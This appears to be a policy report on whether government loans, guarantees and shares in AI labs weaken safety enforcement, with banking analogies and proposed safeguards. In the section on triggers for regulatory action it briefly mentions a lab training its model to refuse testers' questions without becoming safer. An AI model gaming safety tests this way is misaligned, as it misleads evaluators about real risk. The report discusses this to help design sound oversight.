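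Both motives could be genuine, and OpenAI may also have offered 5% of its shares to head off a demand for more. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking 50% of AI companies through a levy paid in shares, and Trump told reporters that making the public partners in AI would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*).

The company's motive matters less than the effect of the government owning the shares, because a fund set up with the best intentions would lose as much from a halt as one that a lab had designed to win favours.

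Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work with the evaluators and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. This should improve the tests, but evaluators who rely on a lab's computers may hesitate to offend it, even if the government has lent the lab nothing.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they have standards to apply.

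These deadlines do not favour the companies with closer financial ties to the government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which has guaranteed part of the Ohio project, all have the same dates to meet. A voluntary accord is weaker than a law with fines, but the administration had opposed such laws since it took office, so choosing an accord is weak evidence that it was protecting an investment.

The accord could produce better evidence later. If, for example, auditors found the same serious gap in two companies' safety controls in February 2027, and the government publicly rebuked only the one without government backing, that would be close to the ideal comparison. But if the companies only have to show the audit results to officials, outsiders will again be unable to tell whether the government treated them equally.

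### France and Mistral

France's dispute with its EU partners in 2023 is the best-known case of a government resisting AI rules while backing a domestic lab. The European Parliament wanted the AI Act to impose binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers instead follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe could end up regulating things it no longer produced.

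Mistral had started that April. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, was one of many investors in its first funding round, which raised €105 million in June. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was an adviser to the company and a shareholder, and he campaigned against strict rules for such models.

France had been more open to regulation before Mistral existed. In May 2022, when it chaired the negotiations between EU governments, it circulated a draft that applied several of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI. The change fits the idea that having a lab to protect made France more lenient. But the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could also explain it, because it turned an obscure technical question into competition over a very valuable industry.

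The public shareholding was probably too small to explain the change. If Bpifrance had supplied a tenth of the first round, it would have had about €10 million at risk, a trivial sum for the French state. Germany and Italy also signed the joint proposal, and although Germany had a lab of its own, Aleph Alpha, Italy had none of similar standing. All three governments wanted European companies to catch up with American ones, which seems to be why France both bought shares in Mistral and opposed the rules.

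France got only part of what it wanted. Negotiators agreed on the main terms in December 2023, EU governments' ambassadors endorsed the text unanimously in February 2024, and the governments gave final approval in May. The act requires all developers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, which very few models had reached at the time.

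The Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. France couldn't block the law alone, because EU governments decide such matters by qualified majority, but its resistance weakened the rules for smaller developers, which then included Mistral. A few weeks after the ambassadors' vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled by France's talk of European independence.

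### How AI companies influence policy

Research on regulatory capture in AI has mostly studied what companies do, not what governments own. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. The channels that they mentioned most often were:

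- setting the policy agenda (15 of the 17 interviews)
- advocacy, such as lobbying (13)
- influence over academic research (10)
- control of information (9)
- officials' respect for the companies' status (7)
- influence over the media (7)

All of these channels could work just as well if the government had no money in the companies. The numbers show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how much it changed policy, and the interviews took place before Washington began to discuss owning shares in labs. They still provide a useful baseline, because if AI policy was already weak when companies controlled the agenda and the information, a researcher can't attribute the same weakness in 2026 to public loans.

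*Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, describes similar influence on the Commission's code of practice, which explains the act's duties for general-purpose models. The groups found that the developers had their own workshops with the experts drafting the code, while most of the roughly 1,000 other participants had much less opportunity to speak. The developers that benefited included American labs in which no EU government owned shares. The Commission could answer that drafters need to hear from those who must follow the rules, since nobody else knows as much about how the models work.

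### Other reasons to be lenient

The Trump administration opposed AI regulation before the government had much money at stake. It revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety in January 2025, over a year before the Energy Department closed its $26.5 billion loan package for Southern Company's utilities, so the loans can't explain the revocation. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the renaming of the AI Safety Institute, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security, which suggests that ideology was the main reason for the administration's opposition.

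The administration then became stricter just as its financial ties to the industry were growing. It announced the Ohio partnership in March 2026, and in June it discussed taking shares in labs and restricted two labs' models. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a shift from a hands-off policy to case-by-case interventions in individual companies. The most likely cause is that Anthropic had shown in April how good its Mythos model was at hacking. New evidence of danger evidently mattered more than the government's possible losses, though these were still small.

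Competition with China is another reason for leniency, and it applies to every American lab. Risk analysts at RANE (2026) warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The administration imposed them anyway, so its fear of falling behind China did not prevent the halts, though it may have helped keep them short.

Donations could explain why the government was gentler with OpenAI than with Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump campaign group in 2025, while Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Two companies are too few to separate the effect of the donations from that of the proposed shares or of Anthropic's quarrel with the Defense Department. A lab that had government loans but supported the president's opponents would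 be a better test.

The economy's reliance on AI investment is the hardest of these explanations to distinguish from a public financial stake, because both give officials a reason to fear a lab's failure. Economic reliance should make a government reluctant to pass strict rules for the whole industry, whereas a loan to one lab should mainly protect that lab. This difference would disappear if the government owned 5% of every leading lab, as Altman has proposed. Officials could then oppose an industry-wide rule to protect both growth and the value of the government's shares, and truthfully cite growth as their reason.

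## Which safeguards could keep lending from weakening enforcement?

The most reliable safeguard is to limit how much the government can lose, because officials then have less reason to oppose halting a model. In the example below, better loan terms cut the expected public loss from a halt by almost 90%. An independent regulator would also help, but since June 2026 the US Congress probably can't stop a president from dismissing the regulator's members. Rules that force regulators to act have worked only partly in banking, because they took effect too late. Laws against bailouts are easy to suspend in a crisis.

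### Limiting what the government can lose

In the decision rule, a financial stake affects a regulator through the expected public loss from a halt (L) and the weight the regulator gives that loss (w). Limiting L is the better place to start because a contract can do it in advance, whereas nobody can measure w.

One safeguard is a cap on the total credit that all ministries together may give one lab. American law similarly stops a national bank, generally, from lending one borrower more than 15% of the bank's capital unless the loan is backed by very good collateral. A government has no capital to measure against, but it could set the cap as a sum of money or a share of a lending programme. The Energy Department doesn't seem to have a tight limit of this kind, because its $26.5 billion package for Southern Company's utilities equals almost half of the lending authority the Trump administration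 had used by October 2026. A cap should also count loans to a lab's landlord and power supplier, because a lab that had reached its limit could otherwise keep benefiting from public credit through them.

The politicians who set a cap on lending can also raise it. Congress has raised, extended or redefined the federal debt limit more than 70 times since 1960. A cap may restrain ordinary lending, but it probably wouldn't stop a rescue.

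The government can also make private lenders take the first losses. Suppose they lend a lab $20 billion and bear the first $5 billion of any loss, while the government covers the rest. If the lab defaults and its chips and buildings sell for $8 billion, the total loss is $12 billion, and the government pays $7 billion. If the lenders instead bore a quarter of any loss, the government would pay $9 billion. Lenders who take the first loss also have a strong reason to monitor the lab, since even a small shortfall costs them money. They may lobby against a halt, but they don't control the regulator's budget or its members' jobs.

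Collateral reduces the government's loss only if it keeps its value during a halt. Chips and buildings mostly do, because another company can use them. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are bad collateral for a government. A ban on releasing the model could make them almost worthless, and after a default the ministry could get its money back only by selling a model that the regulator considered dangerous.

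Lending for a data centre is safer than lending for training a model, because the loan contract can require standard equipment and let the ministry bring in a new tenant without the lab's consent.

### Terms that allow for a halt

Safety covenants, such as a duty to report failed tests, can reduce a lab's control over information, but only if the ministry would actually impose the penalty for breaking them. A ministry could stop the next instalment and ban dividends until the lab complied, rather than demand full repayment. A new minister can easily drop conditions that are only in a contract, as the CHIPS Act awards showed, so Congress would need to put the important ones into law.

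The contract should also say that the government owes the lab and its lenders nothing if a regulator lawfully halts a model. The lab could still sue if an official halted its model out of spite, but the clause would help prevent lawsuits like those that savings and loans brought over goodwill. Some oil and mining contracts instead include a stabilisation clause, which requires the state to compensate the investor for later changes in the law. In a loan to an AI lab, such a clause would require the government to pay compensation for every new safety rule.

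The repayment schedule can also allow for a regulator halting a model. Lenders to power plants often make the borrower keep about six months of payments in a reserve account. A lab could do the same, and the contract could let it postpone repayments for up to a year while a safety order was in force. Interest should keep building up, or the lab would benefit from releasing a model that the regulator had to halt. The private lenders would have to accept the possible delay when they made the loan, and they would charge for it.

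### The $20 billion guarantee with better terms

The original $20 billion guarantee raised the threshold for halting a model from 1% to 2.8% for a regulator that gave the public loss full weight.

Now suppose private lenders bear the first $5 billion of losses. The loan pays only for buildings and equipment that another tenant could use, which raises the amount recovered after a default from $8 billion to $11 billion. The reserve account and postponed repayments limit the rise in the chance of default to 10 points. The expected public loss from a halt is then:

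($20 billion − $11 billion − $5 billion) × 0.10 = $0.4 billion

| Terms, added one at a time | Public loss if the lab defaults | Rise in chance of default | Expected public loss from a halt | Regulator's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original guarantee | $12 billion | 30 points | $3.6 billion | 2.8% |
| Private lenders take the first $5 billion | $7 billion | 30 points | $2.1 billion | 2.05% |
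| Another tenant could use the buildings | $4 billion | 30 points | $1.2 billion | 1.6% |
| Reserve account and postponed repayments | $4 billion | 10 points | $0.4 billion | 1.2% |

The regulator would release a model with a 2% chance of causing the harm under the original guarantee, but would halt it under the new terms.

The result depends on how well each term works. If a slump left the buildings empty and the government recovered only $8 billion, the expected loss would be $0.7 billion and the threshold 1.35%. Postponing repayments might also do little to help a lab that had lost its investors' confidence, because its debt payments could be small compared with its spending on chips. If both terms failed, only the private lenders' $5 billion would protect the government, and the threshold would be 2.05%.

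These terms also make the guarantee less valuable to the lab. If the lab has a 20% chance of default before any halt, the original guarantee has an expected cost of $2.4 billion and the new one $0.8 billion. Lenders would charge the lab more, so the lab would have good reason to argue for weaker terms. A lab that couldn't borrow at all on the new terms would probably be fragile, and fragile borrowers give a government the most reason to oppose a halt.

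### Separating the lender from the regulator

Even a modest loan can influence a regulator if the official who made it is also the regulator's boss. Congress removed this conflict from nuclear power in 1974 by giving safety regulation to a separate agency. It could do the same for AI by moving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation out of the Commerce Department, or by moving the department's investments elsewhere. But the president would still be in charge of both the loan and the regulator.

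For most of the past century, Congress could limit a president's control over regulators by protecting them from dismissal. The law creating the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, let a president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners without claiming any of these grounds. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissals six to three and overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed such protection.

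The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him. It said executive power includes making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them. An AI regulator would have to do at least one of these to halt a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress likely can no longer protect members of a commission with these powers from being fired without cause.

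The majority argues that this makes the president accountable, since voters know whom to blame if he controls every regulator. But voters would also blame him for a loss on a loan to an AI lab, and he could now dismiss an official whose safety order might cause one.

The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, the Court refused by five votes to four to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's governors, while her case continued. The majority saw the Fed as following a tradition of central banks that operated independently of the president, according to *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. An AI regulator couldn't claim such a tradition. The Court left open whether Congress can still protect officials below an agency's leadership from removal, such as the head of a testing laboratory.

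According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require a quorum (a minimum number of members) or a supermajority before a commission acts. For AI, a supermajority rule would protect safety only if the law required approval before a model's release. Suppose a commission has five members, and a lab needs four votes to release a new model. If a president dismissed two members, the other three couldn't approve anything until the Senate confirmed a replacement. But if labs could release models unless four members objected, the same dismissals would leave every lab free to go ahead. Under an approval requirement, an understaffed commission would also hold up harmless models, and the Congressional Research Service warns that quorum and supermajority rules can make an agency slow or unable to act.

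Independent funding protects a regulator from politicians who might cut its budget, but that protection also depends on who runs the regulator. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded through the Federal Reserve instead of yearly votes in Congress, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. Early the next year, the bureau's acting director, a member of Trump's cabinet, requested no money for the following quarter.

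Funding the regulator through fees on labs would make it less dependent on politicians but more dependent on the labs. Washington Mutual, the largest American savings institution, paid 12% to 15% of its regulator's revenue between 2003 and its failure in 2008. If five labs shared the cost of an AI regulator equally, each would pay 20%. Congress could reduce this dependence by setting the fees in law and giving labs no choice of regulator.

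Two proposals in Congress would change who regulates AI. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI. A new agency could start without any loans to protect, although the president could dismiss its head. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want to let the federal government block models and to override state AI laws. That would give the federal government more power to restrain labs but sideline state regulators, which have no federal loans to protect. Congress could preserve the state regulators' role by setting a national minimum and letting states be stricter.

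### Forcing bank regulators to act

A rule that requires action gives a regulator less room to delay. After the savings and loan crisis, Congress adopted such a rule for banks in 1991, called prompt corrective action. It tells regulators what to do as a bank's capital falls. A bank whose capital is at least 5% of its assets normally faces no restrictions. Below 4%, it must produce a plan to rebuild its capital, and it may face limits on growth, dividends and bonuses. At 2%, regulators generally have to close it within 90 days. (The law also uses measures that adjust for the riskiness of a bank's assets.)

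GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined how the rule performed in the financial crisis. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks became short enough of capital to trigger it. Of these, 270 failed, each at a cost to the deposit insurance fund. Another 223 were still short of capital or on the list of problem banks at the end of the period, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 had recovered. The fund's balance fell from $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 to almost $21 billion below zero at the end of 2009.

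Regulators did obey the law. *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?* (Balla, Prescott and Walter, 2015) compares small and mid-sized banks that failed in 1986–1992 with those that failed in 2007–2013. Just before closing, the average bank had capital of about −1.5% in the earlier period, which means regulators had let it stay open while insolvent, and about +1.5% in the later one. Yet the insurer's losses on failed banks rose from about 14% of their assets to 24%.

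A failing bank's assets were worth much less than its accounts showed. Suppose a bank records assets of $100 million and owes $98 million, so it has 2% capital and must close. If the assets sell for only $80 million, the insurer loses $18 million, even though regulators acted when the law told them to. Balla and colleagues found that failed banks' assets were typically worth 75% to 85% of their recorded value. Their paper also suggests that the closure rule, together with higher capital requirements, helped reduce the number of failures.

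Regulators could still choose to act before a bank ran short of capital, but they often didn't. According to GAO, more than 80% of the banks that failed had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. In many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only days before the bank failed or triggered the rule. A joint review by three inspectors general found that regulators had applied the rule properly but that its reliance on capital limited its effect (Federal Reserve OIG 2011).

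GAO recommended adding triggers for regulatory action based on earlier warning signs, such as bad loans or too many loans of one kind. Regulators generally agreed, but the problem came back in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. GAO found that both had strong capital the year before. In 2024 GAO asked Congress to consider requiring regulators to act on unsafe practices before they damage a bank's capital. GAO still lists that recommendation as open.

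Two bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, have since moved in the other direction. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced that a new rule will make examiners put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies and paperwork (OCC, 2026). Under the rule, a practice generally counts as unsafe only if it is likely to cause material financial harm to the bank or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund (Orrick, *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention*, 2026). This may stop examiners from wasting time on trivial faults, but it could also make them wait to act until the damage is easier to prove.

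### What could trigger action against an AI lab?

An AI trigger would need a measure that gives warning before anyone is hurt and that labs can't easily manipulate. Accident counts rise too late to give that warning, much as bank capital often falls only after a bank is in trouble. The amount of computing used in training, which the EU's AI Act relies on, is known early but is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

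A better measure is how often outside testers can get dangerous help from a model. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get help with an attack on a power grid, and all of them fail. The testers can then be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. That isn't very reassuring, because an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would probably succeed at least once in 100 attempts:

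1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 0.63

The testers would need about 30,000 failed attempts to be equally confident that the rate was below 0.01%. Software could make that many, but it might miss a trick that a skilled attacker would find.

A law could then set out steps like those for banks:

| Event | What the regulator must do |
| --- | --- |
| The lab doesn't deliver a required test report | Hold the release until the report arrives |
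| Testers get dangerous help within a set number of attempts | Restrict the model to approved users and demand a plan within 30 days |
| Testers still succeed after the plan's deadline | Withdraw the model within 14 days |

The reporting trigger would be the hardest to dispute, because it is easy to check whether a report has arrived. The other two depend on the quality of the tests. A lab could train its model to refuse the testers' questions without making it much safer, so the testers would have to keep the questions secret and change them often.

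Officials could also weaken the test, as the savings and loan regulator did when it redefined capital. The 1991 banking law suggests a partial solution. If regulators find unsafe practices at a bank, the law lets them treat it as though it had less capital, so they can be stricter than its actual capital level would require. An AI law could let a regulator tighten its test immediately but require it to publish its reasons and wait several months before loosening the test. That would sometimes keep a useless test in place, which is a drawback when the technology changes quickly.

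When a bank failure causes a large enough loss, an inspector general has to examine what the supervisors did. An AI law could require a similar review after any serious incident. The review would come too late to prevent the harm, but officials considering a risky release would know that investigators would read their emails about it if it led to such an incident.

### Making the risk visible

Honest accounting can stop a bad loan before the government has money at stake. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, an agency needs money from Congress to cover a loan's expected cost, so the higher the estimated risk, the less it can lend with the same appropriation. For example, the EFI Foundation estimates that $4.2 billion set aside for loans to vehicle manufacturers could support about $56.1 billion of lending, which implies an expected cost of 7.5% of the amount lent. If officials estimated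 the cost at 15%, the same money would support about $28 billion.

The dispute over fair-value accounting therefore affects how much a government can lend to labs. At the Congressional Budget Office's average fair-value cost for business lending, 8.4%, $1 billion from Congress would support about $12 billion of loans. At the official cost of 0.1%, it would support $1 trillion, so in practice only a separate limit would constrain the agency's lending. Fair value is better suited to loans to AI labs because labs are most likely to default in a slump. But once a ministry has lent, fair value's higher price for risk could also make a halt look more expensive.

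Congress could have an outside auditor, rather than the lending agency, update the cost estimates for loans to AI companies each year. It could also state that a safety order is not a "modification" of a loan, so that government lawyers could not argue that a regulator needs an appropriation before halting a model.

A government could also publish its financial interest in a lab whenever it decides whether to restrain that lab. The notice would list any loans, guarantees or shares and record what the lending ministry had said to the regulator. Outsiders could then compare decisions about labs with and without public money, though publication wouldn't prevent leniency. To keep its loss estimates from being used as an argument against a halt, the ministry could send them to an auditor, who would publish them only after the regulator had decided.

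The Trump administration, which has kept its framework for reviewing new models secret, is unlikely to volunteer details of its own conflicts of interest.

### Planning for a lab's failure

A regulator may be reluctant to halt a model if it expects the lab's bankruptcy to cause chaos. Since the financial crisis, the largest American banks have had to write "living wills", plans for how they could fail without a public rescue. A lab's plan would have to keep important customers running, pay the staff who protect its systems and decide who gets the model weights.

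A bankruptcy trustee normally tries to get the best price for a company's creditors, but the highest bidder for a model might remove its safeguards. Thieves could also copy the weights if the lab stopped paying its security staff. The plan could therefore appoint a custodian for the weights and let the safety regulator veto a buyer. It would also need a reserve to keep the model running for users such as hospitals and tax offices. If that cost $100 million a week, 13 weeks of service would require $1.3 billion.

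Keeping a second copy of the weights in custody gives thieves another target, and a government that held the weights might be tempted to use the model. The custodian could hold an encrypted copy while a court kept the key.

Bank plans haven't always worked. In 2016 American regulators rejected the living wills of five of the country's largest banks. Switzerland had a plan for Credit Suisse, but when depositors fled in March 2023, the government arranged a takeover by UBS instead. UBS agreed to bear the first 5 billion francs of losses on some of Credit Suisse's assets, and the government guaranteed the next 9 billion. UBS gave up the guarantee five months later without using it. Officials trusted a rescue more than the plan, and they might do the same with an untested plan for an AI lab.

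### Laws against bailouts

A credible ban on bailouts would make lenders more careful and reduce the government's implicit exposure. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) reports that Casar and Representative Maxine Waters proposed a nonbinding resolution on 28 October. The resolution (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) opposes emergency loans, share purchases and debt guarantees for insolvent AI companies and for financial firms exposed to them. It says that failed AI companies should go through ordinary bankruptcy.

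The resolution's title also rejects "exceptional regulatory support", which could include lenient safety enforcement. But it covers only companies "facing insolvency or financial collapse", and regulators are probably most tempted to be lenient before that point. It also wouldn't stop help for the whole industry, such as the permitting bill that Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call a bailout.

In *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, a commentary on a conservative website, Bolt (2026) urges Republicans to join Democrats in opposing bailouts. A binding ban is therefore conceivable, but it might not last. In 2008 the Treasury used a fund meant for stabilising the dollar to guarantee money market funds, which many people treat like bank accounts. Congress banned the Treasury from doing that again, but suspended the ban in March 2020 when investors were pulling out of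 money market funds.

A ban could still slow a rescue by forcing Congress to vote on it. But a regulator who expected no rescue might be more afraid of bankrupting a lab, so a ban would work better with a plan for the lab's failure.

### The case for refusing to lend

A government that never lends to a lab has no loan to protect and doesn't need to rely on future ministers to enforce a contract. The Open Markets Institute counts loan guarantees as bailouts and argues that bailouts encourage the excessive risk-taking that leads to worse crises. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* says the US government has already begun to bail out the industry, citing tax credits and the $1 billion loan for the Crane nuclear plant, formerly part of Three Mile Island. But AI Now defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and neither the plant's owner nor its customer, Microsoft,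 was close to collapsing. A loan can still give the government a conflict of interest when the borrower doesn't need rescuing.

Public loans have helped companies build things that private lenders weren't used to financing. According to the EFI Foundation, the Energy Department's loan programmes provided some of the earliest financing for Tesla's first large factory and for the first solar projects above 100 megawatts. Leading AI labs, by contrast, have raised enormous sums privately, and Nvidia has agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's Ohio project. If private lenders won't lend to a lab even with a guarantee like that, they may have a good reason.

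Refusing to lend would also mean giving up safety covenants. This matters little if Congress can pass a safety law, which could impose the same duties on every lab without putting public money at risk. Covenants are more valuable when Congress is deadlocked but the government is lending anyway.

A complete ban on lending would be hard to apply to electricity, because power companies serve homes and factories as well as data centres. A more practical rule would forbid loans and guarantees to labs, and allow loans to a supplier only if it could repay them even if it lost any one lab's business. Georgia Power would probably pass this test, but the Pike County gas plant might not, because its main purpose is to power a campus with one tenant.

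The *Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act*, a bill in the current Congress, would increase the government's exposure. According to congress.wiki's summary, it would speed up large AI data centres and offer loans and guarantees to energy projects that support them. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If its sponsors reintroduce it, they could limit the loans to projects that could still repay if their largest AI customer closed.
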